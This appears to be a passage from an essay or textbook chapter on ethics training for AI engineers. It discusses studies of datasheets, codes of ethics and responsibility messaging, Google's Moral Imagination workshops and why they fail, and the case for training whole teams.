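This benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated. If two models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, averaging their predictions removes (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 of that variance, which is a fifth when *r* is 0.6 and half when *r* is zero. A company therefore has a reason to mix its teams even if no individual member is less biased than the others.

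The four-page published summary gives no effect sizes apart from the one-third figure for effort, so a company can't use it to compare the cost of better data with the benefit. It refers readers to a longer working paper for the full results. A CV that Cowgill (2026) posted in May lists a 2020 conference paper on the experiment but no journal version.

### Datasheets, codes and messages about responsibility

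Engineers seem to make better use of documents about the data they are working with. In Boyd's 2020 think-aloud study, those who had a datasheet explaining the origins and suitable uses of their dataset noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those who didn't. They also relied heavily on the datasheet when working out the details of a problem.

The guide in the bias experiment described a general method, and engineers had to work out how to apply it. A datasheet takes less work to use. It also comes with the data, so an engineer can consult it long after forgetting a training session. But someone has to write it honestly, which will be hard for a company that doesn't know where its data came from.

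The experiment with reminders showed that noticing a problem is only the first step. Boyd later designed a digital guide that helps engineers understand an ethical concern in more depth and find a suitable technical tool. Most of the engineers with the technical guide had failed at roughly these two steps.

A general code of ethics looks less useful. In 2018 McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases and asked what they would do. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics, and found no effect on their decisions compared with a group that wasn't told to. A code may still help in other ways, such as by giving an engineer something to cite when refusing a request, but this experiment didn't test that.

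Telling programmers that they are personally responsible may do more, at least to change what they say they would do. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly assigned 263 American programmers to read either that people control where technology goes and programmers bear responsibility for it, or that technology develops by itself and programmers have little influence. Those who read the first account expressed a stronger intention to correct bias against marginalised groups.

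The difference came from programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. The more egalitarian ones intended to correct bias whichever message they read. This is encouraging because it suggests the message can reach people who don't already agree with it. But the experiment compared two opposite messages, so the second may have discouraged people as much as the first encouraged them. Participants also only stated their intentions and didn't have to correct any bias, and the bootcamp experiment shows that an engineer can still be far from a fairer model even after a reminder.

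### A moral imagination workshop, step by step

Google's Moral Imagination workshops last one or two days and deal with a team's own product. They aim to get engineers to see the moral consequences of their work as part of their job (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, 2023). "Moral imagination" means recognising that one's own view of a decision is limited, then imagining other views that reveal new options or considerations.

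A workshop has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** Facilitators meet the person who asked for the workshop, often a team lead or product manager. They learn about the project and the team, and agree on what the workshop is for.
2. **Reflect.** Facilitators present a "technomoral scenario", a story about a future in which the ethical effects of the team's product have become obvious. Participants play users, affected communities, regulators or people trying to abuse the product, much as players do in the Judgment Call game.
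3. **Articulate.** The team discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what responsibilities the team has and what it is unsure about. Facilitators offer concepts such as fairness or autonomy to people who have an intuition but no words for it.
4. **Action.** The team writes "Responsibility Objectives", which commit it to a particular investigation, design change or review. These go into the documents that the team already uses to plan its work.
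5. **Follow-up.** The facilitators discuss what went well and badly. Where possible, they check later whether the team met its objectives.

A team building the triage agent from the class exercise might role-play as patients and night nurses in the second step. In the fourth step, the team might assign a specific engineer to measure, before launch, how often the agent misses emergencies among patients with limited English.

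Most student modules lack that fourth step. A student who recommends an interpreter in an essay never has to find the money for one, but a team at work can add the task to its plan for the next quarter.

### Why engineers stop taking a workshop seriously

In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 of these workshops, which they facilitated from 2019 to 2025. They argue that engineers engage only if they find the workshop, its facilitators and its content credible, and that this credibility depends on five conditions. They list 24 ways a workshop can fail, 20 of which concern only one condition. The table gives one example for each condition.

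| Condition | What engineers need to believe | One way to fail | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion is about their own work | The scenario is so far in the future that nobody recognises the product | Base it on the team's actual plans |
| Inclusivity | They can safely disagree | Senior people talk and junior people defer | Collect written answers before anyone speaks |
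| Agency | The problem is theirs to deal with | Engineers pass every question to managers, lawyers or users | Ask what the team itself could change |
| Authority | The facilitators know enough to be worth hearing | A facilitator gets a technical point wrong | Add a co-facilitator who knows the technology |
| Alignment | Ethics supports their work | A deadline crowds out everything else | Put commitments into ordinary project plans |

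Interviewees thought tailoring the scenario mattered most. This requires somebody to learn about each project before the workshop begins, so a company can't tailor scenarios if it wants to train thousands of engineers with one slide deck.

Some failures stemmed from engineers' earlier experiences with ethics. Participants who had taken abstract corporate ethics training, or in one case a college philosophy course, often doubted that any philosophical approach was relevant to their job. Others had just been through a disappointing mandatory training or ethics review and now saw ethics as an obstacle. Poor teaching may therefore make engineers less willing to listen to the next person who raises the subject. A hurried university module added to satisfy a guideline could have the same effect.

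Facilitators lost credibility quickly when they made technical mistakes. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the architecture of a complex networked system, and several engineers visibly withdrew. The team rejoined the discussion after a co-facilitator with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held. Other teams didn't recover from similar mistakes. This is a strong argument for pairing an ethicist with an engineer, as many university modules do.

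In another workshop, a senior manager dominated the discussion early on. He presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions already made, then posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone else was supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators had people write before they spoke and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said.

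Elsewhere, calling on quiet people produced short, reluctant answers. Lange and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two of their conditions, because a structure that gives everyone a turn can also make people feel forced to speak. Having people write first is probably safer, since nobody has to perform.

Four of the 24 failures involve conflicts like this one. For example, facilitators with strong technical backgrounds may be so comfortable with how engineers see a problem that they stop questioning it. Connecting ethics to the team's goals makes engineers more receptive, but if facilitators present ethics only as "good for the product", they lose their best reason for opposing a harmful product that sells.

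Teams that wrote concrete objectives into their planning documents showed signs of continued attention to ethical issues after the workshop. There was typically little sign of this after workshops that ended in general discussion. One team had to shelve its objectives after a company restructuring changed the project, but its presentation and internal website about the ethical issues survived, and other teams became interested in them.

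### How much the workshop evidence is worth

This is useful advice from people with a lot of practice, but it doesn't show that the workshops work. Lange and colleagues had no formal outcome measure and no comparison group. They used facilitators' notes, workshop materials, observations of ten workshops and interviews, and studied only some of the workshops in depth. They rightly call their list of failures a set of hypotheses. For example, teams that wrote concrete objectives in their planning documents may have cared more from the beginning, and might have kept paying attention without writing them down.

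The teams had also volunteered, which makes the failures more striking because these people were fairly open to the subject. The successes are less informative, since nobody knows how a team that would never have signed up would respond. Making the workshops compulsory could also change how people respond to them, because facilitators repeatedly met resentment of compulsory training.

All seven authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research. Three still do, and own stock in the parent company, Alphabet. The authors disclose these ties and acknowledge that facilitators may judge their own work too kindly. The paper lists 24 failures, so it is not simply promotional, but insiders may still find it easier to write about an awkward role-play than about a product the company should have cancelled. The workshops invite teams to ask whether they should pursue a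 project at all, but none of the five episodes in the paper ends with a team dropping one.

### Responsibility without power

Critics of this kind of training say that it makes engineers responsible for decisions they don't control. An engineer may notice that a dataset underrepresents women, know how to correct it and want to, but can do little if someone else chooses the data, sets the deadline and decides what counts as a successful launch.

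The bias experiment supports this objection. Its engineers controlled nearly everything about their models except the data, and the data made the biggest difference. In a company, a manager often decides whether to pay for a more representative sample. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, therefore addresses the practical advice on limiting bias to managers.

Studies of engineers also show that they readily hand ethical questions to somebody else. Lee and colleagues (2019), cited by Lange and colleagues, found that engineers rarely discussed ethics unless prompted, even where people talked freely about technical matters. When researchers prompted them, the engineers took a narrow view of their responsibilities and often deflected concerns to managers or the legal system. Google's facilitators heard the same deflection in phrases such as "that's a policy decision".

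An engineer who says that the policy team makes the decision may have learned to avoid responsibility, in which case training might help, but may also be right. A trainer who treats every such answer as an excuse will annoy people who are describing their job accurately. The trainer would do better to ask what the engineer can do before the decision goes to the policy team, such as measuring the harm or proposing an alternative.

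*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The review suggests that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, as the industry calls this work, and that companies have made it more professional and routine. But many practitioners still lack the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well. Toolkits and guidelines have also spread, often with little adaptation to particular products or ways of working.

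If these obstacles remain even though awareness has grown, more awareness training is unlikely to remove them. Training in particular skills may help more, since practitioners lack it.

The review has its own limits. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature describes what practitioners find difficult much better than it shows what would help. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, although they don't present the industry's record as a success.

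The study of American investment advisers also supports the objection, because the older exam had less benefit in firms where misconduct was common.

### Training the team

The best reply is to accept much of this and train whole teams instead of individuals. In their 2023 paper, Lange and colleagues argue that a course for individuals can change what a person believes without helping them persuade anyone else. When an engineer returns from a course and raises an ethical concern, colleagues may not share the vocabulary, may fear an endless discussion or may not see what the concern has to do with the design. A norm can also survive after most people have privately stopped believing in it, because each assumes the others still do. If the whole team attends, everyone finds out at once what their colleagues think.

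Teams at a company like Google also have more power than a single engineer. According to Lange and colleagues, these teams often define a problem and develop a solution before senior managers see either. The team therefore makes many important choices, even if no member could make them alone. This argument is weaker for companies where managers give teams detailed specifications, and weaker still for a freelancer who gets a dataset and a deadline.

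Training might also make other controls work better. Ethics review boards usually see a product late in its development, when changing it is expensive. A team that has already discussed who might be harmed could avoid some problems before the review and give the board better information about the rest. Lange and colleagues present their workshops as an addition to such boards, company principles and compliance rules.

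The argument is plausible, but their 2023 paper makes it only conceptually and doesn't test whether the method works. The 2026 paper is more cautious about what teams can do. It acknowledges that no workshop can settle a structural conflict between commercial pressure and social values, that the facilitators work for the same company as the participants, and that turning ethical commitments into project objectives may reduce them to something easy to manage. It still calls trust within the team "necessary" for responsible innovation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence can support without a comparison between teams.

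A company could test much of this without forcing anyone to attend, by randomly choosing which of the teams that sign up take the workshop first. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had attended could count how many had checked their data for missing groups, changed a design because of what they found, or asked to delay a launch. They could also record how often managers refused these changes or delays, which would show whether the engineers lacked training or permission.
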